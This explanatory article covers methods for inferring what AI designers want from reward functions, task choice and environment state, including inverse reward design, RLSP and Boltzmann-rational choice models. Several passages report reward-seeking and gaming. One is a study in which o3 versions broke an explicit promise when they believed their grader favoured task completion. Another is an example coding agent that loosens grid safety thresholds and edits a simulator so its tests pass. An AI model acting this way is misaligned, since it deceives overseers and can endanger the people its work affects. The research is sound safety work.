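# Inferring designers' goals from task choice and environment state

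## What does it mean to infer a designer's goals from a task?

Inferring a designer's goals from a task means using the task someone gave a machine, and the setting in which they gave it, to work out what they wanted. The designer here is the person or group that chooses an AI system's tasks, rewards and training environment. Since 2017 researchers have built methods for doing this, mostly because people seldom manage to write down everything they care about, and a machine that could fill in the gaps would do less damage. But such inference can also be inconvenient. *Thoughts on Human Models* (Kumar and Garrabrant, 2019) points out that even tasks that seem unrelated to people reveal at least a little about the human motives behind them.

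Kumar and Garrabrant's easy case is designing a transit system for a new city. The problem is hard even to state without describing the people who will ride the system. Their subtler case is a puzzle, which can be entirely abstract and still carry information about its author, especially if the author shaped it to encode a problem that people have. They made this point in a short passage of an essay and measured nothing, so "a little" information could be a negligible amount or a dangerous one.

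Leakage is information about people that reaches a system through material that nobody meant to convey it. It contributes to a human model, which is knowledge inside a system, explicit or implicit, from which one could predict human preferences, judgements or behaviour. For example, a program that accurately predicts whether people would say yes or no to a described outcome is a human model. Kumar and Garrabrant distinguished such models from what people want on reflection, since people also approve of things that merely look good. A system can have a human model to a greater or lesser degree. In *Garrabrant and Shah on human modeling in AGI*, a conversation published by Bensinger (2021), the AI researcher Rohin Shah proposed a scale from 0 to 10 instead of a yes or no, and remarked that any system needs some information about human preferences before it can do something people like.

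It helps for a technical system to be low on that scale because people have to check its work. If the system has little information about what convinces them, a design that looks good to them is more likely to be good. The system would also have less information to use if a fault in its construction ever led it to deceive or manipulate them.

### Three channels

The reward the designer wrote, the state in which people left the environment, and the choice of task can provide information about the designer.

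A reward function scores states or behaviour, and an agent is trained to maximise the score. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) argued that the agent should treat its reward function, which the designer wrote with particular training situations in mind, as evidence of what the designer wants and not as the definition of it.

The environment carries information because people have been living in it. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a robot that starts work in a room with an unbroken vase in the middle. Somebody has been walking around the vase, and so probably cares about it. Humans reason like this all the time. *Traces of Our Past* (Jara-Ettinger and Schachner, 2024) reviews experiments in which young children looked at a picture of a dresser with some drawers open and worked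 out whether a person had been searching or playing, and how sure that person was of where to find what they were looking for. People are less inclined to think that someone made an orderly arrangement if gravity could have produced it.

Task choice is the designer's selection of this task, or kind of task, over the others available. It matters most for purely technical tasks, such as proving a theorem or predicting a protein's structure, whose statements do not mention people. For example, a laboratory that trains a system on protein structures when it could have used card games reveals something about its priorities.

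*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) distinguishes information that people communicate on purpose from information they leak. The state of a room is leaked information. The written reward fits both categories, because the designer means it as an instruction but it can also reveal more than the instruction.

### How a choice becomes evidence

All three channels can be analyzed in the same way. Jeon and colleagues proposed treating almost any human act as a choice from a set of options, in which the person picks roughly the best one by their own standards. To interpret the choice, an observer needs to know what the options were and what the machine would have done under each. For instance, when somebody presses a robot's off switch, the alternative was to let it carry on, so the robot can infer that stopping was probably better than whatever it was about to do.

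The mathematics usually uses a Markov decision process (MDP), which describes a decision problem by its states, the actions open to an agent (anything that picks actions, such as a robot, program or person), the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward function. In a simplified version of an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a robot must reach a target on the far side of a lawn. The states are squares on a grid, the actions are moves to neighbouring squares, and every move succeeds. The robot gains 10 points for reaching the target and loses 1 point for every square it enters.

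A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions from start to finish, and its reward is the sum of the rewards along the way. Going straight across the lawn takes five moves, four of them onto grass, for a total of 10 − 5 = 5. Going round on the path takes nine moves, for a total of 1, so a robot that maximises this reward crosses the grass.

Now suppose the designer may or may not mind that. If she minds, each square of trampled grass costs her 2 points, and the crossing is worth 5 − 8 = −3 to her. The function that includes this cost, if she has it, is her true reward, which nobody has written down. What she actually writes is the proxy reward. Say she has two options, to include a penalty of 2 points per grass square or to leave it out. The penalty sends the robot round; without it the robot crosses. By her own true reward the results are worth:

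| | Penalty written, robot goes round | No penalty, robot crosses |
|---|---|---|
| She minds | 1 | −3 |
| She does not mind | 1 | 5 |

A faultless designer would write the penalty exactly when she minded. Real ones forget things and misjudge what a rule will do, and the standard way to allow for this is to assume a Boltzmann-rational chooser, who picks option $c$ from the available set $C$ with probability

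$$P(c) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, r(c))}{\sum_{c' \in C} \exp(\beta\, r(c'))}$$

where $r(c)$ is the true reward the option leads to. The parameter $\beta$ stands for how reliable the chooser is. At zero the choice is random, and as $\beta$ grows the best option wins almost every time. For any value in between, mistakes are common when little is at stake and rare when a lot is. In the table the better option leads by 4 points in both rows. With $\beta$ at about 0.55, the designer writes the penalty with probability 0.9 if she minds and 0.1 if she does not.

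Bayes' rule turns this around. It multiplies the probability an observer gave each hypothesis beforehand (the prior) by the probability of the observed choice under that hypothesis, then rescales so that the results add up to one. Suppose the robot starts at 50/50 on whether the designer minds, and then finds a grass penalty in its reward function:

$$P(\text{minds} \mid \text{penalty}) = \frac{0.9 \times 0.5}{0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times 0.5} = 0.9$$

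Entropy, $-\sum p \log_2 p$, measures the uncertainty that remains. An even split between two hypotheses has an entropy of 1 bit and a 90/10 split has about 0.47, so the penalty has removed about 0.53 bits of uncertainty. Kumar and Garrabrant's "a little" can also be measured in bits.

The answer is only as reliable as the assumed $\beta$ and prior. Halving $\beta$ lowers the posterior (the probability after the update) to 0.75. If the robot had started out 90% sure that the designer did not mind, the same penalty with the original $\beta$ would have brought it to 50/50 and raised its uncertainty from 0.47 bits to 1 bit. A surprising observation should make a confident robot less certain, although uncertainty cannot rise on average over the possible observations.

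The inference also depends on the list of options, which is easier to overlook. Suppose the designer could have written the penalty as either 2 points or 2.1, which send the robot along exactly the same path. The formula now counts three options instead of two, and the posterior after seeing a penalty falls from 0.9 to about 0.84. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (Pitis, 2026) traces this kind of problem to a requirement behind the Boltzmann rule, that the relative odds of two options stay the same whatever else is on offer. This is reasonable for options that are truly separate but fails for near-duplicates. Pitis also offered the rule as a standard for how artificial agents should choose, so the derivation is not evidence that people choose this way. Jeon and colleagues gave a more modest case for applying it to people. They showed that if we assume only that a person falls short of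 the best option by a given amount on average, the Boltzmann distribution is the one that adds no further assumptions. But they warned that when the options are implicit, as a designer's nearly always are, the observer may guess them wrongly and infer a worse reward.

Likelihood ratios from different sources of evidence can be multiplied if the observations are independent given the true reward. Suppose the robot also notices that the lawn is untrodden, and thinks this is three times as likely if the designer minds the grass being walked on. The odds that the designer minds then rise from 9 to 1 to 27 to 1, a probability of about 0.96. If the lawn were fenced off, the untrodden grass would not support this inference, because it would be untrodden whether or not the designer minded.

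### Four things one might infer

The 0.9 in this example is a probability about one designer and one robot, so it does not support a broad claim that the robot "knows about people". That claim could refer to at least four kinds of knowledge: what this designer wants from this task, what people want in general, how people think and make mistakes, and how the system's makers train and judge it. Evidence for one kind is not evidence for the others.

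The designer's penalty for going on the grass doesn't show what people want in general. She may be keeping the robot off the grass because wet turf clogs its wheels, while her neighbours picnic on theirs. To infer what people in general want for lawns, the robot would have to assume that she is typical, and the penalty is no evidence of that. Even inferring the goals of a system's users from those of its designer is uncertain. Jeon and colleagues listed the unclear relationship between the two groups' objectives among the risks of their own approach.

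How people think and err is a separate subject with its own data. Ho and Griffiths (2021), in *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models*, distinguished forward models, which predict what people will do given their goals and beliefs, from inverse models, which infer goals and beliefs from actions. In one line of work they reviewed, researchers collected human choices between more than 10,000 pairs of gambles, and a neural network trained on this data predicted the choices better than any existing psychological theory. A system trained on these choices would learn a lot about how people handle risk, but nothing about whether this designer cares about her lawn.

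An inverse model does need a forward model inside it, though, and the grass calculation used one when it fixed $\beta$. If the designer reliably wrote the opposite of what she wanted (a negative $\beta$), the same penalty would put the probability that she minds at 0.1. No designer is that contrary, but people do err in consistent directions, and a single fixed $\beta$ treats every error as random noise. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem in reinforcement learning from human feedback, where a system learns a reward function from people's comparisons of its outputs. In the Linda problem, one of the paper's examples, people read about an outspoken former activist, and most judge her more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller, which is impossible. The researchers used a language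 model to estimate how likely each recorded preference was to reflect such a bias, and lowered $\beta$ for the suspect ones. Models trained this way favoured the biased answers less often, even when simulated biased labels outnumbered sound ones by three to one.

In a system's own training, what the grader rewards and what the designer wants usually coincide, and when they do, behaviour alone cannot show which of them the system is tracking. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated the two in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run without safety training and made two copies of each. One copy learned from invented documents that its grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. The other learned the reverse. Both then faced a coding task that they could complete only by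 breaking an explicit promise. For a version from late in the run, the copy taught that its grader rewarded finishing the task broke the promise 87% of the time, compared with 9% for the other copy. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%.

The experiment shows that a model's belief about its grader can steer its behaviour against its belief about what the developer wants, which is reason enough to count the two separately. Because the researchers planted these beliefs, the experiment does not show that a model can work out its grader's preferences from the tasks it receives. A system can also know its grader without knowing anything about people, for example by learning which proofs a proof-checking program accepts. If a person marks the proofs and the system learns what that person tends to let through, it has a human model.

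## What does a reward function reveal about what its designer wanted?

The grass calculation above was a small case of inverse reward design (IRD), which infers the true reward from the proxy reward and the environment for which the designer wrote it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues developed IRD to address a familiar kind of accident, in which a reward function works in the situations its designer thought to check, but the robot then meets one she didn't anticipate. In their running example, she writes a reward for grass and dirt, and the robot meets lava.

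### The reward design problem and its inverse

The designer's problem has four parts: the true reward, a world model (an MDP without its reward function), the set of proxy rewards she could write, and a prediction of how the robot would behave under each proxy. She has to pick the proxy that would lead the robot to earn the most true reward in that world. In the inverse problem, the true reward is unknown, and the robot has to infer it from the other three parts and the proxy she picked, by working out which true rewards would have made that proxy a sensible choice.

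Hadfield-Menell and colleagues connected the two problems by assuming that a designer is likely to write a proxy reward to the extent that, in the training environment, it leads to outcomes she actually wants. Its effects elsewhere don't change this likelihood, because she did not consider them.

To put this into a formula, describe each trajectory by a list of features, such as the number of grass squares and lava squares the robot enters. The true reward is a weighted sum of the features with weights $w^*$, and the proxy is another weighted sum with weights $\tilde w$. Let $\tilde\phi$ be the average feature list of the trajectories that the robot takes in the training environment $\tilde M$ when it follows the proxy. Then

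$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*, \tilde M) \propto \exp\left(\beta\, w^{*\top}\tilde\phi\right)$$

This is the Boltzmann rule again, where $\beta$ is the designer's reliability. The proxy's weights affect the probability only through $\tilde\phi$, the behaviour they produce. If two proxies send the robot along the same route through the training environment, they are equally likely under any true reward, so the robot learns nothing from which one the designer wrote.

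### Lava on and off the training map

Suppose the robot assigns probability 0.5 to each of two possible true rewards, one that penalizes lava and one that is unaffected by it. The designer can write a proxy reward of either kind. If the training map has no lava, both proxies produce the same route and earn the same true reward, so she is equally likely to write either one, whether or not she wants the robot to avoid lava. The robot's posterior therefore stays at 0.5 for each true reward, whichever proxy she writes.

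The formula gives that answer even when the proxy includes an explicit lava penalty. This is hard to believe of a real designer, who must have thought about lava to write the penalty. IRD leaves out that evidence because it uses only behaviour in the training environment.

Now put lava on the short path across the training map. The lava-neutral proxy sends the robot through it and the lava-averse proxy sends the robot round, with these true rewards:

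| | Lava-neutral proxy, robot crosses | Lava-averse proxy, robot goes round |
|---|---|---|
| Designer is neutral | 10 | 9 |
| Designer is averse | 0 | 9 |

With $\beta$ at 1, a neutral designer writes the lava-neutral proxy with probability $e^{10}/(e^{10}+e^{9})$, about 0.73. An averse designer writes it with probability $1/(1+e^{9})$, about 0.0001, because it would cost her nine points. If the robot finds the lava-neutral proxy, Bayes' rule gives

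$$P(\text{neutral} \mid \text{neutral proxy}) = \frac{0.73106}{0.73106 + 0.00012} \approx 0.9998$$

The same reward function carried no information about lava on the first map and almost a full bit on the second. A robot with the reward function but no record of the training environment could not determine which conclusion to draw.

If the designer had written the lava-averse proxy instead, the posterior on aversion would have reached only 0.79, a gain of about 0.25 bits. This evidence is weak because a neutral designer loses only one point by writing that proxy, so she writes it 27% of the time.

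Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared this to the way people interpret language. A listener who hears that some of the apples are red usually concludes that not all are, because a speaker who meant all would have said so. Bayesian models of what linguists call pragmatic interpretation begin with a literal listener, who takes words at their agreed meaning, and a speaker who chooses words with that listener in mind. A pragmatic listener then infers what the speaker probably meant from that choice of words. In IRD the designer is the speaker, and a robot that simply maximises the proxy is the literal listener. The missing lava penalty is informative when lava was on the map, just as "some" is informative when the speaker could have said "all".

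*Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) applies a similar analysis to instructions for AI agents. The user's prompt is the proxy reward, and the true reward is the intent behind it, including alternatives the user rejected but didn't write down. IRD would be harder to use in this setting because an agent rarely has a record of the situations its user had in mind.

### Computing the posterior

With two proxies the sums are easy. In general the posterior is

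$$P(w \mid \tilde w, \tilde M) \propto \frac{\exp\left(\beta\, w^{\top}\tilde\phi\right)}{Z(w)}\, P(w)$$

where $P(w)$ is the prior. The normalising constant $Z(w)$ takes every proxy the designer could have written, values the resulting behaviour by the candidate weights $w$, and adds up the exponentials. It differs from one candidate to the next, so the robot can't ignore it. In the lava example, the lava-averse proxy is worth 9 to both designers and the numerators are equal. The whole shift to 0.79 comes from $Z$: the neutral designer had something better to write and the averse one did not.

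A designer could write infinitely many proxies, and evaluating each one requires solving a planning problem. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two approximations. In the first, the robot samples a finite number of proxies, plans a route for each and sums over the sample. They found that including the candidate $w$ itself in the sum helped.

Their second approximation sums over possible trajectories instead of possible proxies, which turns the problem into inverse reinforcement learning, the inference of a reward from demonstrations. The robot works out how it would behave in the training environment under the proxy, then treats that behaviour as if an expert had demonstrated it $\beta$ times, with a larger $\beta$ for a designer it considers more reliable. This approximation therefore treats a reward function as only a compact description of good behaviour in the training environment.

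### Acting on the posterior

A robot can be appropriately uncertain about what its designer wanted and still walk into lava. Suppose it trained without lava and now finds some on the short path. It considers three kinds of designer equally likely: one who dislikes lava, one who is indifferent to it, and one who likes it as much as the first dislikes it. Crossing is worth 0, 10 or 20 respectively, which averages 10, while going round is worth 9. A robot that maximises expected reward therefore crosses, just as it would if it were certain that lava didn't matter.

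Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore used risk-averse planning. The robot draws a set of weights from the posterior and picks the route with the best worst case, here the one that goes round. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows the same effect with a reward inferred from demonstrations. In a small gridworld with one tile of unknown reward, a planner that used the average reward valued crossing the tile at 8.0 and going round it at 5.2. When the planner subtracted two standard deviations from the reward, the value of crossing fell to 2.7 and the planner went round.

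A worst-case planner needs a reference point, because adding a constant to every feature can reverse its choice, though it makes no difference to a robot that maximises expected reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues got the best results by comparing each option with the average features from training, which made the robot fall back on its training behaviour. They suspected that this worked because their test maps resembled the training map. They also found it safer to take the worst case separately at each step than once for the whole route. A finite sample may contain one set of weights that penalises lava and another that penalises something else, but none that penalises both.

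### Lavaland

"Inverse Reward Design" tested its method, IRD, in a gridworld called Lavaland. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava, 66.5% dirt and 28.5% grass. The true reward favoured reaching the target quickly, staying off the grass and avoiding lava. The paper compared the share of runs in which IRD robots touched lava with the share for a robot that took the proxy reward literally.

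In the two simpler versions, the robot had features that identified the terrain. One version had a separate indicator for lava, and the weight on that indicator made no difference on the training map. The other tested reward hacking, where an agent scores well on the proxy in a way the designer did not want. Two sensors gave matching readings in training, but on the test map one read lava as grass and the other read it as the target. The literal robot could head for the lava, depending on which sensor its proxy relied on. The IRD robot could not tell which sensor the designer cared about, and it headed for the target that both sensors identified.

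The harder versions had no lava indicator. Each square produced 50 numbers drawn from a distribution that depended on its terrain, and the designer forgot that lava existed. The intended proxy was +1 for the target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. To define it on the raw observations, the researchers either fitted a linear function to 1,000 examples of the three familiar terrains, or trained a classifier to label each square as one of the three and attached the rewards to the labels.

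IRD robots touched lava less often than the literal robot in both simple versions, and the results were similar with raw observations. Many different reward functions fitted the familiar terrains equally well but disagreed about lava, so the worst case for lava was bad. Every method had much more difficulty with classifier features. The classifier had to give lava some label, and there was a fair chance that it would label at least one lava square as the target, which attracted the literal robot. The IRD robot planned on terrain that the classifier had already labelled. It had to find a linear function of the raw numbers that reproduced the behaviour, and the uncertainty around that function, but the labels are not a linear function of those numbers.

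The experiment is better evidence that doubt is useful than that a robot can work out what a designer wants. The IRD robots learned only that they had no evidence about whether the designer disliked lava. The measure also favours caution, since a robot that never moved would have scored perfectly. No person wrote any of the rewards, and in the two simple versions the researchers picked the proxy at random.

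Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged several limits. A robot that avoids whatever it has not seen will avoid a giant pot of gold as well as lava. The inference is slow because it requires solving planning problems. They used linear rewards, and the method can't be expected to work unless the candidates include something close to the true reward. For instance, if the features were the red, green and blue values of each square, probably no weighted sum of them would capture what the designer cares about.

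Inverse Reward Design models designer error only as random noise with a fixed $\beta$, and the lava example shows how much the inference depends on this assumption. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the designer never noticed the lava on her training map and picked between the two proxies by tossing a coin. The posterior on neutrality after a lava-neutral proxy then drops from 0.9998 to 0.97, which reduces the odds from about 5,900 to 1 to about 29 to 1.

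### Getting more evidence from the designer

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected follow-up questions to be the real remedy. *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (Hadfield-Menell, 2021) works out when a robot has reason to defer to a person. If the person always chooses correctly, the robot never loses by giving her the chance to switch it off, and it gains if its planned action might be either good or bad for her. In the lava example at 50/50, a robot that asks first scores 10 if the designer is neutral and 9 if she is averse, for an average of 9.5, compared with 9 for going round without asking. Once the posterior is at 0.9998, asking adds less than 0.002 points.

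A robot has no reason to let a person switch it off if it is sure of her preferences and expects her to make mistakes. For example, a self-driving car that takes a toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch. But a robot that is too confident about what its designer wants also loses its reason to consult her.

People usually tune one reward function until it works in all their test environments, and a change that fixes one environment often breaks another. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan, 2018) lets designers write a separate reward for each environment. It then multiplies the inverse reward design (IRD) likelihoods, assuming that each reward depends only on the true reward and its own environment.

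They tried this with 30 people on grid worlds and 60 on a simulated robot arm. On average, participants finished 51.4% faster than when they designed a single reward for all environments. The robot's regret in new environments, its shortfall from the best achievable true reward, was 69.8% lower. However, the researchers showed participants the route that a hidden true reward produced and asked them to reproduce it with sliders, so the studies tested how well people can encode a goal they are given, not how well they know what they want.

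The method worked best when each environment contained three or four of the five kinds of terrain. With two or all five, it did about as well as the usual process. Ratner and colleagues also found that when few reward functions would produce the right route in an environment, designers had a harder job, but the reward function they ended up with ruled out more alternatives and the robot did better in other environments.

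Even a reward function that works perfectly in one environment reveals only which behaviour is best there. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a flight-booking assistant. Alice adjusts its reward function until it picks the $7 nonstop daytime flight she wants. She would pay $3 to avoid an overnight flight, but she never says so because the assistant never wrongly picks one. To learn this preference, the assistant asks her to choose between two deliberately incomplete reward functions. With the first it would book a $6 overnight flight, and with the second an $8 daytime flight. She picks the second, so the assistant infers that avoiding an overnight flight is worth more to her than the $2 difference in price.

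Comparisons between inferior options can reveal a lot about what a designer wants. If a designer who makes no mistakes picks the best of five reward functions that lead to different outcomes, her answer is one of five possibilities and provides at most 2.3 bits of information. Enough pairwise comparisons would reveal her full ranking, which is one of 120 possibilities and provides up to 6.9 bits. In tests with simulated designers, asking them to pick from small sets of reward functions led to better choices in new environments than standard IRD after as few as five questions, even when the researchers selected the sets at random.

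They also tested the method with a wrong list of candidates. When the true reward included interactions between features but the inference assumed a simple weighted sum, the assistant became confident and chose badly. Their method doesn't solve the lava problem either, because if a feature never appears in the training environment, no question about behaviour in that environment can reveal its weight.

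*Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) combined such questions with worst-case planning. A more direct remedy is to change the environment. In *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021), the robot proposed new environments to the designer, who revised her reward to suit them. The robot picked the environment from which it expected to learn the most about the true reward. In the lava example, it would propose the map with lava on the short path, which offers about 0.53 bits of information on average, because a map without lava offers 0 bits.

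He and Dragan tested this on a simulated car that had to merge into another lane, with 14 robotics experts from their own institution as designers. The resulting rewards led to fewer violations, such as collisions and driving off the road, than rewards designed on random environments or the most crowded ones. Some of the most useful environments looked easy. In several of them the car narrowly avoided a collision, which broke none of the researchers' rules but was clearly not how the designers wanted it to drive. The robot can only propose environments that its simulator can generate, so it will never propose one with lava if the designer forgot to include lava in the simulator.

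### How much a proxy needs to contain

Some recent methods guard against flawed proxies without reconstructing what the designer wanted, so they need less of a model of the designer than IRD does. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) keeps the designer's proxy and corrects it only where it gives too much reward. It locates these errors by having people compare an agent's behaviour under the proxy with that of a reference agent. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) trains an agent against a set of plausible proxies that correlate well enough with the true reward. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) weakens the agent's learning wherever the proxy is likely to be badly wrong.

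Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, asked how much information about the true reward a proxy would have to contain before a very capable agent could safely maximise it. They considered rewards that score only outcomes, not the actions that lead to them. In one of their examples, a coding agent runs an energy grid's software and is rewarded for having few outages and passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, then edits the simulator so that the tests still pass.

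They called performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold $V$, which is at most what an agent with no information about its task would achieve by flailing around harmlessly. To stay above the threshold, the mutual information between the true reward $r^*$ and the proxy $\hat r$ must satisfy

$$I(r^*; \hat r) \ge \frac{1}{p}\, d_{\mathrm{KL}}(V \,\|\, b)$$

Here $b$ is the average true reward from competently pursuing an arbitrary goal, plus half a standard deviation. The term $d_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures the difference between two coins that land heads with probabilities $V$ and $b$, and it grows as good outcomes become rarer. The chance that a capable agent could bring about a particular outcome, averaged over environments, is at most $p$. When $p$ is tiny, most outcomes the designer might specify are impossible, so the proxy must cover many alternatives.

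Marklund and colleagues suggested that describing a single outcome for the coding agent could take terabytes, and that there might be millions or billions of outcomes to list. The step involving terabytes is doubtful, because the bound depends on how rare acceptable outcomes are rather than on how long it takes to describe one in full. With $V$ at 0.5, $b$ at 0.01 and $p$ at one in a million, the bound is about 2.3 million bits, or less than 300 kilobytes. The theorem also assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning about one gives no information about the others. A second version allows perfect generalisation within groups of similar outcomes but none between groups. Human preferences are more regular than either version assumes, and IRD relies on that regularity whenever it applies a weight from one map to another.

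The bound also applies only to a proxy that the designer fixes in advance. To avoid it, Marklund and colleagues proposed either limiting how hard the agent optimises or continuing to update the proxy with feedback, questions and evidence from the environment. They proved that, with the right limit on optimisation, an agent can do better than the uninformed agent even if its proxy contains very little information.

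The same paper's more useful result for leakage is that a proxy built from a message of $k$ bits contains at most $k$ bits about the true reward. Three weights stored at 16 bits each can therefore reveal no more than 48 bits about the designer, however well the robot reasons, while a reward model trained on thousands of human comparisons could reveal far more. But 48 bits are enough to single out one possibility among about 280 trillion. If a system already has a detailed model of what people tend to want, a short reward function could be enough to identify which of those things its designer wants.

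## What does the state of an environment reveal about the people who shaped it?

People leave evidence of what they want in the places where they live and work, such as a vase still unbroken in the middle of a room. Shah and colleagues developed an algorithm, reward learning by simulating the past (RLSP), that infers people's reward function from one observed state of their environment by considering the histories that could have produced it.

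Someone who gives a robot a job can usually say what should change, but nobody lists everything that should stay the same. *Learning preferences by looking at the world* (Shah and Krasheninnikov, 2019) describes a robot waiter that earns 1 point for each dish it serves. It might track dirt over the furniture or knock over a cabinet of wine bottles, because its reward function covers neither. The owners forgot to mention these things, but they had kept the furniture clean and the bottles upright, which the robot can see on its first day.

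### An intact vase as evidence

Suppose Alice has four equally good routes across a room, and three of them would break a vase. If she cares about the vase, she takes the safe route. If she doesn't, she picks a route at random and the vase survives one time in four. A robot that starts at 50/50 and finds the vase intact calculates

$$P(\text{cares} \mid \text{intact}) = \frac{1 \times 0.5}{1 \times 0.5 + 0.25 \times 0.5} = 0.8$$

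Suppose the robot knows that Alice has crossed the room three times, choosing independently each time. A careless Alice would have left the vase intact with probability 1/64, so the posterior probability that she is careful rises to 64/65, or about 0.985. An intact vase after one crossing removes 0.28 bits of the robot's uncertainty, and after three crossings it removes 0.89 bits.

If none of the four routes passes the vase, it survives whether or not Alice cares about it, so the robot still puts the chance that she cares at 50%. Similarly, inverse reward design (IRD) left the robot uncertain about lava when the training map had none.

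Shah and Krasheninnikov explained the inference in terms of effort. Keeping a vase intact in a busy room takes care, so few reward functions would lead to an intact vase. Dust collects on the vase without any effort and would do so under almost any reward function, so a dusty vase is no evidence that Alice likes dust. A basket of apples beside an apple tree is good evidence that she wants apples, because somebody had to pick them.

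### How RLSP works

RLSP treats the state that the robot first sees, $s_0$, as the last frame of a film whose earlier frames are missing. Like IRD, it assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of features, such as the number of broken vases. Alice's weights are $\theta$. The probability of the last frame is

$$P(s_0 \mid \theta) = \sum_{s_{-T},a_{-T},\ldots,s_{-1},a_{-1}} P(s_{-T}) \prod_{t=-T}^{-1} \pi_t(a_t \mid s_t, \theta)\, P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

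Here $P(s_{-T})$ is the probability that Alice started in a particular state $T$ steps earlier. At each later step, $\pi_t$ is the probability that she took action $a_t$, and the last factor is the probability that this action led to the next state. RLSP assumes that Alice is Boltzmann-rational, so she usually picks actions that lead to more reward over the remaining steps. The sum covers every history that ends in $s_0$. If Alice crosses the room once, only the safe route leaves the vase intact, so the sum has a single term, which is 1 for a careful Alice and 1/4 for a careless one.

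The algorithm searches for the weights that make $s_0$ most probable. It starts with a guess and uses gradient ascent, repeatedly adjusting the guess in the direction that raises the probability fastest. If the robot had watched Alice's whole walk, it could compare the features along the way with those expected from someone with the guessed weights, then raise the weight of any feature that turned up more than expected. RLSP makes this comparison for every possible past and averages the results, counting each past in proportion to its probability given the observed state and the current guess.

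For example, suppose the only feature is whether the vase breaks, and the first guess at its weight is 0. Someone with that weight would break the vase 75% of the time, but the vase never breaks in any past that ends with it intact. The gradient is 0 − 0.75, so the weight goes down. At a weight of −3, the expected breakage is 13% and the gradient is −0.13. The gradient never reaches zero, because a stronger aversion always explains the intact vase slightly better.

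A prior that favours weights near zero keeps the estimated weight from becoming ever more negative. If the prior is a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the estimate is about −0.62. The estimate is negative because the vase is intact, but its magnitude depends heavily on the prior.

RLSP produces only this single best estimate. Shah and colleagues also wrote a version that samples many candidate rewards from the posterior, but found it relatively noisy and slow. With a single estimate, a robot can't distinguish a feature that Alice doesn't care about from one she never had a chance to affect, since both get a weight near zero. An IRD robot tracks its uncertainty about the weights, so it can be cautious about the unfamiliar feature.

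### Five gridworlds

Shah and colleagues built five gridworlds in which the robot's stated reward could leave out something Alice wanted. The robot added the reward inferred by RLSP to the stated one, and the researchers tuned their relative weights.

The experiments compared RLSP with three alternatives. One robot followed the stated reward literally. Another paid a penalty for any change to the features of the initial state. The third used relative reachability, which penalises a robot for making other states harder to reach than if it had done nothing. Such penalties also discourage changes that people want. Shah and Krasheninnikov suggested that a robot sent to get coffee might buy a cup, because making one would affect the water and the coffee maker.

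| Gridworld | Stated reward only | Penalty for any change | Relative reachability | RLSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room with vase | fails | succeeds | succeeds | succeeds |
| Toy train | fails | fails | succeeds | succeeds |
| Apples | fails | fails | fails | succeeds |
| Batteries, full reward stated | succeeds | only if the penalty is small | only if the penalty is small | succeeds |
| Batteries, part of reward stated | fails | fails | fails | succeeds |
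| Far-away vase | fails | succeeds | succeeds | fails |

In the first room, Alice told the robot to go to a purple door and forgot to mention the vase on the way. RLSP inferred a penalty for broken vases. It also inferred a small reward for standing on carpets, because most of Alice's possible routes happened to cross them.

The toy train ran around a track and would break if the robot stepped on it. The robot penalized for any change broke the train immediately, because a broken train stays in the same place. RLSP put no weight on the train's position, because the position would have changed regardless of what Alice wanted.

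In the apple world, Alice had started with an empty basket, which now held two apples. The RLSP robot kept picking apples even though the stated reward was zero. In the battery world, one of two batteries was missing and the train was still running. RLSP inferred both that Alice wanted a running train and that she disliked having batteries around, since either preference would explain the observed state. The robot delivered the remaining battery to the train even when the stated reward covered only reaching the door. Shah and colleagues were unsure whether such initiative is desirable, because a robot might perform the task it has inferred instead of the one Alice set.

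These tests show how the method behaves, but they can't show how often it would work in a real house. The researchers chose the starting and observed states, gave the robot a perfect model of each world, and wrote the list of features by hand.

### Where Alice started, and how long ago

RLSP failed when the vase stood far from Alice's shortest path but directly on the robot's. No reasonable route from Alice's known starting position would have touched the vase, so finding it intact gave little evidence that she cared about it. The robot therefore inferred a weight near zero for breaking the vase and walked through it.

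The agent avoided the vase when the researchers replaced the known starting state with a uniform distribution over all states. Some of the histories it then considered began at the purple door, where the shortest route would have broken the vase.

In the four-route example, suppose the robot thinks Alice is equally likely to have started somewhere with no route past the vase or somewhere with three dangerous routes out of four. A careless Alice would then leave the vase intact with probability (1 + 0.25)/2 = 0.625, so the posterior probability that she cares is 1/1.625, or about 0.62. This is between the 0.5 for a vase she could not have reached and the 0.8 for a vase that was definitely in her way. Shah and colleagues saw the same weakening in the ordinary room, where the uniform prior reduced the inferred penalty for breaking the vase.

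This repair relies on a mistaken inference. The robot that knew Alice's starting point correctly treated the intact vase as no evidence about her preferences. The robot that did not know it credited her with avoiding a vase she had never been near. That mistake led to the right behaviour because the true reward penalised broken vases. If Alice had not minded broken vases, the same ignorance would have sent the robot on a pointless detour.

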